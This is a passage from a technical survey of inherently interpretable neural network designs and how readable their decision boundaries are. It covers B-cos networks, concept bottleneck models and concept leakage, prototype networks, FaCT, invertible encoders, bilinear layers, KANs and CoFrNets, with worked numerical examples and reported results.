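B-cos networks are in one respect harder to describe than ReLU networks. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear formulas, so in principle we can list them all. In a B-cos network, the formula usually changes with every change in the direction of x. Take a network with three positive inputs, B = 2 and two layers. The first layer has the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so its outputs are proportional to x1², x2² and x3². The second layer has the vector (1, 0, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for class 2. The two classes tie where

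x1² = 0.6·x2² + 0.8·x3²

This is a curved cone, and no finite list of flat pieces describes it exactly. At a point on the cone, the difference between the two rows of W(x) is proportional to (x1, −0.6·x2, −0.8·x3). This vector is perpendicular to the cone at that point, so the explanation gives the boundary's exact direction there. It gives a different direction at most other points. (Any fully connected B-cos network has this property, but convolutional ones need not, because they divide by the length of each patch separately.)

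Away from the boundary, W(x) can be misleading about what would change the score. In the single unit with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the scaled weights are (0.6, 0), so x2 contributes nothing. But raising x2 from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.8 to about 1.54, because it turns x away from w. Raising x1 from 3 to 4 adds about 1.03, although the scaled weight on x1 is only 0.6. W(x) correctly divides up the score the network gave, but it doesn't predict the score for a slightly different input, which one needs to find the boundary.

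Böhle and colleagues' best reply is that W(x) directly reflects weights that the network learned once and uses for every input, and the image only determines how strongly each weight counts. The same method explains hidden units. In one layer of a DenseNet, they found features that responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks of birds and faces with headgear, across different sizes, colours and poses. Someone who knows these features can expect a new photograph with wheels to activate the wheel feature. FaCT, a later design, builds its explanations from features of this kind.

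The reply rebuts the charge that the weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't make the boundary readable. In a deep network the image also determines how the layers combine, and a reader would have to work that out again for every input. The features' names also come from extreme cases, as feature visualisations do, so they may not fit images near the boundary. Böhle and colleagues didn't test whether people who had studied many explanations could predict the class of a new image.

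### Adding a global part

NIMO, a model for tables of data, tries to answer the objection by combining fixed weights with input-dependent ones. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025) object in *NIMO* that models with a completely new set of coefficients for each input give up any general account of what a feature does. Their model computes

f(x) = β₀ + Σ_j x_j·β_j·(1 + g_j(x₋ⱼ))

The coefficient β_j is the same for every patient, while the correction g_j comes from a neural network that takes all the features except x_j as input. Xu and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average is 0, and they force g_j to be 0 when all the other features are at their average. For an average patient, β_j is therefore the effect of feature j on the predicted risk, and g_j adjusts this effect for other patients.

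In a test with a known formula, data came from

y = 3·x1·(1 + tanh(10·x2)) − 3·x2·(1 + sin(−2·x1))

plus a little noise, along with a third feature that had no effect. NIMO recovered the coefficients 3, −3 and 0, and the corrections as well. On three larger synthetic datasets it had the lowest error of the six methods compared, though the data again followed NIMO's own form. On three real datasets, it did about as well as the alternatives on two and best on the third. All of these tasks predict a number, but the model also works for classification.

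The fixed coefficients give limited information about the model. In the formula above, the coefficient of x1 is 3 when x2 is exactly average, but about 5.3 when x2 is a tenth of a standard deviation above average. For most of the data it is close to either 0 or 6, so a coefficient of 3 is accurate for very few patients.

For classification, the same thing can mislead a reader about where the boundary is. If the XOR points are moved to (±1, ±1), class 1 contains the two points whose coordinates have opposite signs. NIMO can solve this with β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0 and a correction g₁ that is −2 at x2 = 1 and 0 at both x2 = 0 and x2 = −1. The score is then −x1 when x2 = 1 and x1 when x2 = −1, which is positive only for the two points in class 1. Someone who read only the fixed coefficients would conclude that x2 doesn't matter and that the boundary is the line x1 = 0, which misclassifies two of the four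 points.

Because g_j doesn't take x_j as an input, NIMO is also limited in what it can fit. Xu and colleagues show that it fails on y = x1² + x2² + x3² but fits the data perfectly once someone adds the squares as extra inputs. An expert might know which squares to add for a table with a dozen columns, but nobody knows which functions of a photograph's pixels would make the boundary simple, so the network has to learn them.

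## Simple boundaries over learned concepts and prototypes

One family of designs splits a classifier into an encoder and a final rule. The encoder g, usually a deep network with no restrictions on what it computes, learns to turn an image x into a list of features g(x). The final rule f, often a single linear layer, turns those features into class scores, so the whole classifier computes f(g(x)). If f is linear, the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space, even if it curves sharply in image space.

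Suppose an input has two coordinates and the encoder computes two concept scores, c1 = x1² and c2 = x2². The final rule assigns class 1 if c1 + c2 is above 1. The boundary is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) on a plot of the concept scores, but a circle of radius 1 on a plot of the inputs. Anyone who knows the two scores can classify an input by adding them. But the four inputs (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) all have the scores (0.36, 0.64), so we can't tell from a point on the line which input it came from.

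An ordinary classifier's last layer also applies a simple rule of this kind, but its inputs are hidden units with no known meaning. The designs in this family give the inputs a meaning or use few enough of them to study.

### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) uses concepts that people chose in advance as features. Every training image is labelled with these concepts as well as its class. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts include bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and the final rule predicts how severe the arthritis is. For bird photographs, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the rule predicts which of 200 species the bird belongs to. The concepts form a bottleneck because the image can affect the prediction only through them.

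Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the final rule learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the final rule then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising class loss + λ · concept loss. A small λ lets the encoder alter the concepts if this improves the class predictions.

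The table compares them with a standard network that ignores the concept labels. The knee error is a root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Bird species correct (%) | Bird concepts correct (%) | Knee error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0 | 96.6 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7 | 96.6 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 96.9 | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 82.5 | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. With 112 concepts, a concept accuracy of 96.6% means an average of nearly four mistakes per photograph.

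A person can correct those mistakes by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the concept's value, and the final rule recomputes the grade. The correction moves the point in feature space, perhaps across the boundary, without changing the image. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No doctors took part, and the bird simulation assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute.

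Corrections did not always help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, inserting the true concepts slightly increased its error. The features still had the concepts' names, but the final rule had learned to use other information in them. The main knee models used a small three-layer network as the final rule, so their boundaries in concept space were not flat. A linear rule was about as accurate before corrections but benefited less from them, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

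Concepts can also make a network rely less on irrelevant cues such as the background. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and a different kind during testing. The standard network's accuracy was 37.3%, and the joint bottleneck's was 51.8%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds, and the background is a poor predictor of it.

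In the bird models the final rule is linear, so the boundary between two species is a hyperplane in concept space. For each of the 112 attributes, the difference between the two species' weights measures how strongly it favours one over the other, which is much easier to understand than a weight on a pixel. But this explains only the last step. The encoder predicts whether the wings are black, and finding the images where that prediction changes is the original problem again, with "black wings" as the class. A change too small to see might flip several concepts at once.

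A correct concept prediction also does not show that the encoder used the right part of the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found this by using saliency maps to examine concept predictors for the same bird and knee images. Although saliency maps are weak evidence of which parts of an image a network uses, high concept accuracy is no evidence of this.

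### Concepts that leak

A more serious problem is that a concept score can encode information other than the concept. Suppose two species both have black wings, but the second has glossier ones. The encoder gives "black wings" a score of about 0.7 for the first species and 0.9 for the second. The true concept label is 1 for both, yet a final rule can separate them with a threshold at 0.8. Someone who reads the explanation will believe that black wings made the difference, when it was the gloss. If an expert then corrects a bird of the first species from 0.7 to 1, the rule will misclassify it as the second.

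This is information leakage. Write C for the true concept label, Ĉ for the encoder's score and Y for the class. The mutual information I(C; Y) measures how much uncertainty about the class disappears once we know the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage about the class as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

If the two species in the example are equally common, the true label gives 0 bits of information about the species, while the score gives nearly 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

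Joint training encourages leakage because it trains the encoder to improve the class predictions. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that leakage also happens without joint training, even through concepts unrelated to the class. Three fixes failed to stop it: training the encoder before the class task was known, adding free features to hold the extra information, and making the concept scores statistically uncorrelated. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains the leakage by comparing graded scores to a projection of the data onto a few directions, which keeps some of the data's structure regardless of what the directions are called.

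Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it by ranking the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. It then trains a linear classifier on only the first few learned concepts, which should predict the class poorly, and compares it with one trained on the true labels of the same concepts. Averaging the gaps in performance as more concepts are added gives a leakage score, which is near 1 if the learned concepts carry a lot of information that the true labels don't.

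The direct fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final rule uses it, as in the hard concept bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding turns both 0.7 and 0.9 into 1, so the gloss can no longer affect the result. It also gives the boundary a simple structure. With k concepts there are at most 2^k patterns of zeros and ones, and all images with the same pattern get the same class, so the class can change only where some concept flips. But each concept flips on the boundary of a deep network, whereas the gates of a deep linearly gated network flip on hyperplanes. Some leakage can also remain after rounding, because the encoder's mistakes may be more common in one species than in another.

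### The case for letting concepts leak

These repairs reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" can't recognise reptiles from its concepts alone, however well it predicts them. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some leakage, which should be kept from interfering with corrections.

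His remedy adds a term to the training loss. For every training image, it sets all the concepts to their true values, recomputes the class and penalises any error:

L_int = average of loss( f(g(x) with the true concepts inserted), y )

This term rewards a final rule that uses the true concepts properly and relies on the other features only for information the concepts lack. If we give this term all the weight, we train the final rule as in an independent bottleneck.

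He tested it on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid model with 500 additional free features identified 73.3% and still improved when he corrected its concepts. The hybrid's concept predictions were almost as good as the independent model's. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same concepts in both models, about as many as for two independent models with different random starts. Without the extra term, only 2.0 of the hybrid's five largest weights matched the independent model's.

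In another experiment, he trained an ordinary network with no loss for predicting concepts, while overwriting some of its hidden units with true concept values. The units still learned to predict those concepts, with an average AUROC of 80.8%, where guessing gives 50%. Correcting units during training can evidently determine where a network stores a concept.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are much weaker evidence that the hybrid is as interpretable as the independent model. The hybrid's boundary is flat in a space of 522 dimensions, but only 22 of them have names. The hybrid correctly classifies at least 25 birds in every hundred that the independent model gets wrong, and the unnamed features probably account for most of them. Comparing the five largest weights can't show this, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large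 ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model couldn't explain those birds either, since it gets them wrong. That is a good reason to prefer the hybrid as a classifier. But someone reading the leak-free model knows that the listed concepts determine every answer, so they can predict its mistakes.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector of numbers instead of a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this leaves more room for leakage and may make the models less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga found that these models respond well to corrections because training inserts true concepts at random. Both claims can be true, since a model can respond correctly to a named concept while also using much other information.

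### Concept bottlenecks in language models

The incomplete list is an even bigger problem for language. When a language model writes text, the possible next words are its classes, and it is hard to imagine a list of concepts that could predict them all. Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 design, CB-LLM, that adds a free pathway alongside the concepts. Training is meant to remove all information about the concepts from this pathway, because a second copy of a concept there could make a person's correction ineffective. The pathway can still carry information that no concept covers, so the explanation remains incomplete even if corrections to the named concepts work.

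Codebook features, another design in the survey, don't need concept labels. The model replaces each hidden state with a combination of a few vectors from a fixed, learned list, and people try to name the vectors afterwards. The list limits what information can pass through, as rounding does in an image bottleneck. Gao and colleagues note that the published results cover only fairly small language models and a few tasks.

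### Fewer weights in the final layer

Even a perfect set of concepts leaves a lot to read. The linear rule for 200 species and 112 concepts has 22,400 weights. One can shorten it by adding a penalty on the sizes of the final layer's weights W:

class loss + λ · Σ |W_ij|

This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on only a few features. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Madry, 2021) applies this idea to trained networks by refitting the last layer and leaving the encoder unchanged. The few remaining weights describe the last step exactly, but the features still need names, and a feature can be as complicated as the encoder allows. In the extreme case, the encoder computes each class score itself, and each class needs only one weight.

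Lu and Yang (2019), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, limit how many features pass through the hidden layers. At each layer, learned switches send some features directly to the final linear layer and the rest to the next hidden layer. Training fixes these switches, so they don't depend on the input, unlike the gates in a ReLU network. A penalty on the number of features sent to the next hidden layer favours sending features to the final layer early.

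Their toy example has three inputs. The class is 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and x3 is above 0.5. The trained network sent x3 directly to the final layer and used only one hidden layer for x1 and x2. We can write down a rule of this kind ourselves:

x3 − ½ − 10·v, with v = |x1| + |x2| − |x1 + x2|

One layer of ReLUs can compute a feature v that is 0 if x1 and x2 have the same sign, and otherwise twice the smaller of their absolute values. The boundary is a straight line when plotted in terms of v and x3. In the original input space, it is flat at x3 = ½ where the signs of x1 and x2 agree and rises steeply where they differ, so the rule errs only in a thin strip. A person can understand this boundary because v has a simple meaning. In an image network, the features that skip the later layers may be simple, but those that pass through all the later layers are as hard to interpret as before.

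### Filters that match object parts

Concept labels are expensive, so Zhang, Wu and Zhu tried to learn features that people can interpret without them in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). Their method pushes each filter in the higher layers to respond to only one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head, rather than to both its head and its leg.

A filter's outputs form an n × n map, with one number for each position in the image. The method finds the largest number on the map and multiplies the map by a template centred there. With the paper's settings, the template falls to zero at a distance of n/4 steps, and the network discards everything farther out. During training, an additional loss encourages the filter to be active at a single place in images of its own category and inactive in images of every other category. Training assigns each filter to the category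 that activates it most, without using part labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on animal photographs in which people had outlined the parts. A filter's score is the share of images in which its active area overlaps enough with the part it matches best. The table gives results for six animals.

| Network and task | Part score, ordinary | Part score, interpretable | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, interpretable (%) |
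|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one animal against the rest | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| VGG-S, one animal against the rest | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7 | 95.5 |
| VGG-16, all six animals | 0.723 | 0.897 | 89.7 | 91.6 |
| VGG-S, all six animals | 0.435 | 0.601 | 78.2 | 86.1 |

The part scores improved in every case, but some of the gain comes from how they were measured. Zhang and colleagues measured the interpretable networks' maps after applying the templates, which leave only one compact area, while the ordinary filters had no templates. Accuracy fell by two or three points on the simpler task and rose on the harder one. The interpretable networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain some of the rise. Zhang and colleagues expect accuracy to fall a little with many more categories, because each would get only a few filters.

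Most of the filters represented heads. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show how a head must look for the network to answer "dog" and not "cat". The final rule isn't simple either, because several fully connected layers with their own nonlinearities follow the filters.

### Prototypes

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The encoder divides a photograph into a grid and computes a feature vector z for each patch. The network also stores prototypes, vectors of the same length, with ten for each bird species. The similarity between the photograph and prototype p_j comes from the closest patch:

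s_j = max over patches of log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ), with d = ‖z − p_j‖

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. A linear layer adds up the similarities, with positive weights on a species' own prototypes.

During training, a prototype can be any vector, so it initially has no image to show a reader. At intervals, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a patch in its class's training images, and that patch then serves as the prototype's picture. The explanation of a prediction consists of pairs of patches, such as the throat of the bird being classified and the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow from the training set, each pair with a similarity score and a weight.

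With a single patch and one prototype per class, the boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the two prototypes, where z is equally far from both and the two similarities are equal. With several prototypes and many patches, the boundary bends, but every part of it still depends on distances to patches that people can look at.

The distances are in feature space, though, and an unrestricted encoder can place two patches close together that look nothing alike to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that specially made noise or faint JPEG compression artefacts could change which patches ProtoPNet matched. A reader who sees two matching throats assumes that the match is based on colour or pattern, when it may be based on compression artefacts.

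PIP-Net, a prototype network from 2023, addresses this by changing the training. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example with different colours or cropping, and trains the encoder to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. As a result, some changes that people ignore no longer affect the similarity. This works only for the kinds of change used in training, and it can't make the encoder respond to everything that matters to people.

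A second failure is that the pictures can mislead. In a deep network, a patch's feature vector depends on a much larger area of the image than the patch itself, so the box drawn around a bird's throat may leave out pixels that produced the match. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) criticises such crops and enlarged heatmaps as approximations, and points to newer prototype networks that use B-cos encoders, in which the match can be traced exactly to pixels. This makes the picture accurate, but the encoder's measure of similarity can still differ from ours.

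### FaCT: from pixels to concepts to the output

FaCT itself traces concepts in both directions, without prototypes or concept labels. It starts from a trained B-cos network, whose outputs are sums of input contributions, and inserts a sparse autoencoder between two of its layers. If z is the feature vector at one position in the image, the autoencoder computes

u = ReLU(Wz)

z̆ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_K v_K

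u₁ to u_K are the activations of K concepts, and each v is the vector that its concept adds to the reconstruction z̆. Training makes z̆ as close to z as possible. FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and most versions keep only the 16 or 32 most active at each position.

Researchers usually attach sparse autoencoders to trained networks for analysis. The network continues to use the original activations z, so information missing from the reconstruction z̆ can still affect the prediction. FaCT instead feeds z̆ into the later layers, so they receive only the information the concepts contain. This reduces accuracy somewhat.

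All the remaining layers are B-cos layers, so a class score is an exact sum over concepts:

score of class i = Σ_k contribution of concept k to class i

The autoencoder has no biases, so each concept's activation is also an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score, and a map showed which pixels had activated it. The same algebra can be used between layers, for example to calculate how much an early "curve" concept contributes to a later "wheel" concept.

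Inserting the autoencoder lowered the B-cos networks' accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on ImageNet and less than one point on bird photographs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured whether a concept highlights similar things in different images, judging similarity by the features of a separate network, DINOv2. In one DenseNet layer, this consistency score was 0.39 for FaCT's concepts and 0.11 for the network's original units. Volunteers also rated the concepts as easier to interpret, but these ratings don't show that anyone could use the concepts to predict the network's answers.

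All classes share the same concepts, which is useful for comparing two classes near a boundary. When the network mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball, concepts for the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs contributed to both scores, and a few others contributed to only one. Subtracting one class's contributions from the other's, concept by concept, gives an exact account of why the photograph fell on the wrong side of the boundary. An ordinary B-cos explanation would show only which pixels were involved.

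To check the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance. The class score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by FaCT's contributions than by two common estimates. At an earlier layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The cause was a small set of concepts that were active in every image, which the researchers suspect represent average features. Nobody can name such a concept from the images that activate it, but it may still favour one class over another.

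The concepts also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different sparsity settings produced similar concepts, with stability scores of 0.70 and 0.76, where 1 would mean identical sets. So a FaCT explanation is exact for a given autoencoder, but another autoencoder could divide the same computation into different concepts.

FaCT explains more of the encoder than the other concept designs because it shows which pixels activated a concept in a given image. But it doesn't provide a rule for which images will activate that concept. The weights that connect pixels to concepts change with every image, as in any B-cos network. If the autoencoder is in an early layer, the weights that connect concepts to classes also change with every image, so the boundary isn't flat even in concept space.

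### Decoding the boundary into images

Most encoders discard information. In the circle example at the start of this section, four inputs had the same concept scores, so nobody could recover the input from a point on the boundary line. *Interpretability Through Invertibility* (Sixt et al., 2021) uses an encoder that discards nothing, so every point in feature space belongs to exactly one input.

A common way to build such an encoder is to split the list of numbers into two halves, a and b, at each layer, and compute

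a′ = a

b′ = b + t(a)

where t can be any network. To undo the layer, we compute t(a) again, which is possible because a hasn't changed, and subtract it from b′. The next layer swaps the halves, so that every number gets its turn. The encoder can be deep and nonlinear, but we can run it backwards exactly.

The final rule is linear, with a score of w·z + b for the features z and a boundary where the score is zero. The nearest boundary point in feature space is

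z′ = z − ((w·z + b) / ‖w‖²)·w

Running the encoder backwards from z′ produces an image on the network's decision boundary. Starting from a point slightly farther in the same direction produces an image on the other side. *Linking in Style* also made images that cross the boundary, but it needed a separate image generator and a regression fitted between the generator and the classifier. Here the classifier itself produces the image, with no approximation apart from rounding.

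For example, suppose a single layer maps the inputs x1 and x2 to the features z1 = x1 and z2 = x2 − x1², and class 1 is the points where z2 is positive. The boundary is the straight line z2 = 0 in feature space and the parabola x2 = x1² in input space. The input (1, 3) has the features (1, 2). The nearest boundary point in feature space is (1, 0), which decodes to the input (1, 1) on the parabola. But (1, 1) is 2 away from (1, 3), while another point on the parabola, near (1.67, 2.80), is 0.7 away. The decoded image is therefore exactly on the boundary, but it may not be the boundary image closest to the original.

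That can be an advantage, because the closest boundary image usually differs from the original by noise too faint to see, while a step in a well-trained feature space can change the image visibly and meaningfully. Whether it does depends on the encoder, since invertibility guarantees only that the decoding is exact.

Sixt and colleagues also move in directions perpendicular to w. This changes the decoded image but not the score, so a person can see what the classifier ignores. From a point on the boundary, the same steps move along the boundary.

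The encoder's features have no names in this design, so a person has to learn what the boundary means by comparing decoded images. The encoder needs as many features as the image has pixel values, because it could not be inverted with fewer. For a 784-pixel digit, the boundary therefore extends in 783 independent directions, and each series of images follows only one path along it.

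## Layers and wiring that make the weights themselves readable

Concept and prototype networks have a readable last step, but their encoders are as hard to read as any other deep network. Part of the difficulty comes from ReLU, which makes a unit's weights matter on some inputs and not on others. Some designs replace ReLU with an operation that is easier to analyze algebraically. Others keep an ordinary activation function and remove most of the connections.

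### Bilinear layers

Grosse solved XOR by adding the product x1·x2 as an extra input, which works only if someone knows which product to add. A bilinear layer learns its own products. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

(w·x)(v·x)

This product replaces the activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed how to read such a layer. If a class score adds up the units with output weights p_a, then

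score = Σ_a p_a(w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ_a p_a w_a v_aᵀ

Q has a row and a column for every input, and the entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product x_i·x_j. Since x_i·x_j equals x_j·x_i, we can replace both entries by their average without changing the score. The resulting symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on. Multiplying an eigenvector by Q only rescales it, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. With eigenvectors of length 1, the score becomes

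score = Σ_k λ_k(e_k·x)²

This formula is exact, and we can compute it from the weights without running the network on any data. For an image classifier, each eigenvector is a picture. An image that strongly matches either the picture or its negative raises the score if λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative.

XOR shows how this works. Use inputs of 1 and −1, and take one unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so the score is x1·x2. It is 1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ, so a negative score means class 1. The matrix wvᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and averaging gives

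Q = [ 0 ½ ; ½ 0 ]

Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue ½. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. After scaling both to length 1, we get

score = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4

The first term is large when the inputs have the same sign, and the second when they have opposite signs. They are equal where x1 = 0 or x2 = 0, so the decision boundary is the cross formed by the two axes. The two eigenvectors and their eigenvalues determine this boundary completely, whereas pictures of the two hidden units in the ReLU network for XOR did not determine its boundary.

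With more classes, the boundary between classes i and j is the set where xᵀ(Q_i − Q_j)x = 0. This one equation holds over the whole input space, whereas a ReLU network needs a separate one for each linear region. In a single layer without biases, doubling every input multiplies every score by four and never changes the class, so the boundary has to be a cone or a set of planes through zero. Adding biases also allows shapes such as ellipses and hyperbolas, but nothing more complicated than a quadratic surface.

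### Digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST digits and on clothing images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom curve. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but some detected strokes that a 5 doesn't have. In the clothing classifier, the eigenvectors detected edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

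The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they don't depend much on the random initialization. But they were clean only when training added noise to the images. Without noise, they concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a forerunner of this work, also found that noise and a penalty on large weights made the features more interpretable.

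These descriptions come from people looking at pictures, as with feature visualisation, but Pearce and colleagues also tested them by trying to fool the network. They used the eigenvectors for the digit 3 to calculate patterns to add to other digits, without training anything or running the network. The patterns lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, and the network misread many of the digits as 3s. A network trained without noise could be fooled by changing only outer pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of the images. This weakness was visible in the eigenvectors before anyone tried to exploit it, which is good evidence that reading them tells us something about the boundary.

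They also tried the method on a puzzle that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023, which was to find the secret rule a network had learned for labeling digits. Under the rule, an image was "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A bilinear network trained on the same task had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the secret picture. The rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because (e·x)² is large for both a picture and its negative. Other researchers had also already published the answer.

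### Bilinear layers in language models

Bilinear layers can replace the transformer layers that process each position separately between attention layers. In a six-layer model of children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a unit-like feature that responds when a negation such as "not" coincides with features favouring a negative next word. The feature then makes positive words more likely. This interaction is easy to see in the weights because the layer multiplies the two factors, and neither has much effect alone. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example.

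The bilinear model performed slightly worse than one with SwiGLU, a related layer used in many current language models. SwiGLU also multiplies two sums but passes one of them through a nonlinear function first. When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. With equal training time, the gap was 0.001. Pearce and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Noam Shazeer, in which bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and nearly as well as SwiGLU.

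The largest bilinear model they trained from scratch had 335 million parameters. They also converted TinyLlama, an already trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually straightening the nonlinear function in its SwiGLU layers. After extra training on 400 million tokens (words or parts of words), the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of TinyLlama given the same training without conversion.

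Stacking bilinear layers restores non-linear capacity but makes the boundary much harder to read. The first layer computes products of two inputs and the second computes products of those products, so the scores contain terms with four inputs. With L layers, terms can have up to 2^L inputs. For a 784-pixel image, a quadratic score has about 308,000 coefficients, and a score with four-input terms has about 16 billion. The second layer's eigenvectors are still exact, but they describe combinations of first-layer outputs, not pixels.

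In a deep model, we also need to know which output directions to examine. For a single-layer digit classifier, these are the ten class scores. For the language models, Pearce and colleagues got them from sparse autoencoders, which need data, so how simple the weights look depends partly on the autoencoder. Training it 16 times longer raised the average correlation between its features and their two-eigenvector approximations from 0.17 to 0.59, but hardly changed its reconstruction error.

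### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, learns a curve for each connection instead of a weight, and its units only add. The curves are usually splines, which consist of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The survey by Gao and colleagues gives the formula for n inputs as

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1

Every φ and Φ is a function of one variable, so a person can plot it. The formula comes from Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold's theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region has this form. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the curves are smooth enough to read.

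XOR needs only a few simple curves. One unit computes s = x1 + x2 and another computes t = x1 − x2, so the four curves leading into them are straight lines. The output adds s²/4 and −t²/4. This is the bilinear score again, so the boundary is the same cross.

Removing unimportant connections from a trained KAN and replacing the remaining curves with familiar functions sometimes gives a short formula for the whole network. This is most useful for problems with a few inputs that are meaningful by themselves. For an image with 784 pixels, a first layer with 32 units has 25,088 curves. Each curve shows how one pixel affects one sum, but the next layer applies more nonlinear curves to that sum, so the pixel's effect on the boundary depends on the other 783 pixels.

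KANs keep a nonlinearity but learn its shape during training, so their readability doesn't come from limiting what the network can represent. In practice, according to Gao and colleagues, a 2025 comparison by Hou and colleagues found that KANs often need much more computation than ordinary networks, train less stably and perform worse as the model or the number of inputs grows. Gao and colleagues don't say in their summary how large the accuracy gap is or at what size it appears. The limitation is still serious, because ordinary networks are hardest to read on high-dimensional inputs such as images.

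### CoFrNets

Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *CoFrNets*, replace the activation function with 1/z. Their network consists of "ladders", which are continued fractions:

f(x) = a₀ + 1/(a₁ + 1/(a₂ + …)), with a_k = w_k·x

Each step of a ladder takes the reciprocal of the result so far and adds a new weighted sum of the raw inputs. Each step has only one weight per input, far fewer than an ordinary layer. The final score is a weighted sum of the outputs of several ladders. Puri and colleagues prove that enough ladders can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the design doesn't limit non-linear capacity in principle.

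Even a short ladder has a curved boundary. If a₀ = x1 and a₁ = x2, the score is x1 + 1/x2, which is zero on the hyperbola x1·x2 = −1. The score also jumps from very negative to very positive across the line x2 = 0, so the predicted class can change there without the score passing through zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the network replaces any denominator between −0.1 and 0.1 with 0.1 or −0.1, which limits the size of the jump but doesn't remove it.

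We can interpret a ladder in two ways. The first computes the score's gradient at one input, which gives a local explanation like a saliency map. The second expands the ladder into a sum of powers and products of the inputs, which describes the ladder more generally. This expansion recovered the formula of a two-variable test function quite closely. But the number of possible terms grows quickly, and Puri and colleagues show only local explanations for images.

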